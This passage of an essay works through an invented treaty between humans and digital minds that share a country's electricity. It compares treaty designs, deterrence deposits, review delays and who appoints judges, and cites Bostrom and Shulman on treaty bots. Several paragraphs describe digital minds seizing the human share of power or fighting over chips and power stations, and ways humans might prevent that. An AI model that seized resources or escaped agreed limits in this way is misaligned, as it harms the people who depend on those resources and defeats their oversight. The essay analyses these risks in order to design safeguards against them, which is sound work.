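In this invented example, a country has 10 million people, 1 million digital minds and 10,000 megawatts of electricity. Each digital mind needs one kilowatt to run at full speed. An agreement gives digital minds 1,000 megawatts and humans the other 9,000. In return, digital minds do agreed work and do not interfere in human government. The number of digital minds then grows tenfold, to 10 million, while new power stations raise the supply to 16,000 megawatts.

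With fixed terms, the digital minds still receive 1,000 megawatts, while humans have 15,000. Each digital mind gets 100 watts, so either they all run at about a tenth of full speed or nine in ten are idle.

An adjustment clause that promised one kilowatt per digital mind would reward copying. The digital share would rise to 10,000 megawatts and the human share would fall to 6,000, a third less than at signing. At 16 million digital minds, humans would have no electricity. A safer clause would give each side half of any new supply. Digital minds would then have 4,000 megawatts, or 400 watts each, and humans 12,000. Making copies would not gain anyone a larger share, and the parties would not have to decide what counts as one mind.

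A standing institution could consider what each side needs. It might decide that humans can manage with 10,000 megawatts of electricity, give digital minds 6,000, and limit copying until the next power station opens.

| Design | Who could breach | Who would notice | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Humans at first, by cutting the supply; later digital minds, by taking more | Both sides, almost at once | Lost trade, and perhaps a fight |
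| Adjustment clause | Whoever runs the meters, by understating new supply | The other side, if it can read the meters | Arrears with interest, if anyone can enforce them |
| Standing institution | Either side, by ignoring, underfunding or abolishing it | The institution, and the public if it publishes its findings | Whatever penalty it can impose without the offender's help |

Suppose the institution could make each side deposit something valuable, which that side would forfeit if it broke the treaty. As in the worked example of bargaining, a permanent gain is worth ten times its yearly amount. At signing, humans could permanently gain 1,000 megawatts by cutting off the digital minds. A deposit worth 10,000 megawatts for one year, slightly more than the human share for a year, would deter them.

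After the growth, digital minds under the safer adjustment clause could gain 12,000 megawatts a year by seizing the human share. To deter them, the deposit would have to be worth 120,000 megawatts for a year, or thirty years of their own share. Under the institution's more generous award, it would still have to be worth about 17 years of their share. Lost trade and damage from a fight would reduce these figures, but the difference between the two sides is very large.

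A deposit that restrains humans at the start would therefore probably not restrain digital minds later. Humans would also need some way to prevent a seizure, such as power stations that digital minds could not operate, or several digital groups with separate supplies and reasons to oppose one another. Humans would have to arrange this while they were still strong enough to insist on it.

### When review is slower than growth

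If the digital population doubles every four weeks, it grows tenfold in just over 13 weeks. The Waitangi Tribunal's urgent inquiry into the Treaty clauses took 101 days from claim to report, in which time the digital population would grow twelvefold. A two-year review would allow for 26 doublings, or a 67-million-fold increase. Hardware would run out long before then, so the two sides would probably fight over chips and power stations before the review ended.

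The delay could seem far longer to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human minds. At a thousandfold speed, a two-year review would feel like 2,000 years to the claimants. Many might be erased before it ended, because owners would have an economic reason to replace obsolete minds with newer ones.

The agreement therefore needs an automatic rule for the period of a review. It could keep the existing shares and give no extra power to copies made after the review began. Operators could save those copies and run them later, which is impossible with human children. But freezing the shares gives humans a reason to stall, much as Canada refused arbitration in Nunavut while it kept the money it owed. A deadline for the judges would help, with new supply divided equally if they missed it.

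Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public, and that humans could pay it once the danger has passed. This would make a freeze fairer, but digital minds would have to trust humans to keep one more promise.

### Who appoints the judges?

If humans appoint all the judges, digital minds will be in the position of the Lakotas, whose 1868 treaty with the federal government let federal officials decide complaints. If each side appoints judges in proportion to its population, digital minds will control the court as soon as they are numerous enough to threaten humans. Equal numbers from each side would avoid both outcomes but could lead to deadlock. The Nisga'a fisheries committee has equal representation, but a Canadian minister makes the final decision. The two sides would therefore need to choose a tie-breaker before a dispute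 arises.

A digital judge may also have opinions shaped by the company that trained it, and someone could alter or replace it without anyone noticing. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement permanently. To guard against hidden flaws, they suggest that the less sophisticated side design the bot and the more sophisticated side inspect it. This works only if the less sophisticated side can build a capable enough bot. Humans may be able to do this only early on, when they know least about what the agreement will have to cover. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making too many permanent choices early.

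They also suggest using AI systems as neutral arbitrators of fact, which is a narrower and safer role. Such a system could establish how much power each side had used, and a mixed panel could then decide the consequences.

Long terms for the panel's human members would help too. A judge with a seven-year term might serve through the whole reversal, hearing complaints against humans at first and against digital minds later. If both sides expected this when they signed, each would have a reason to choose judges who were fair to the other.
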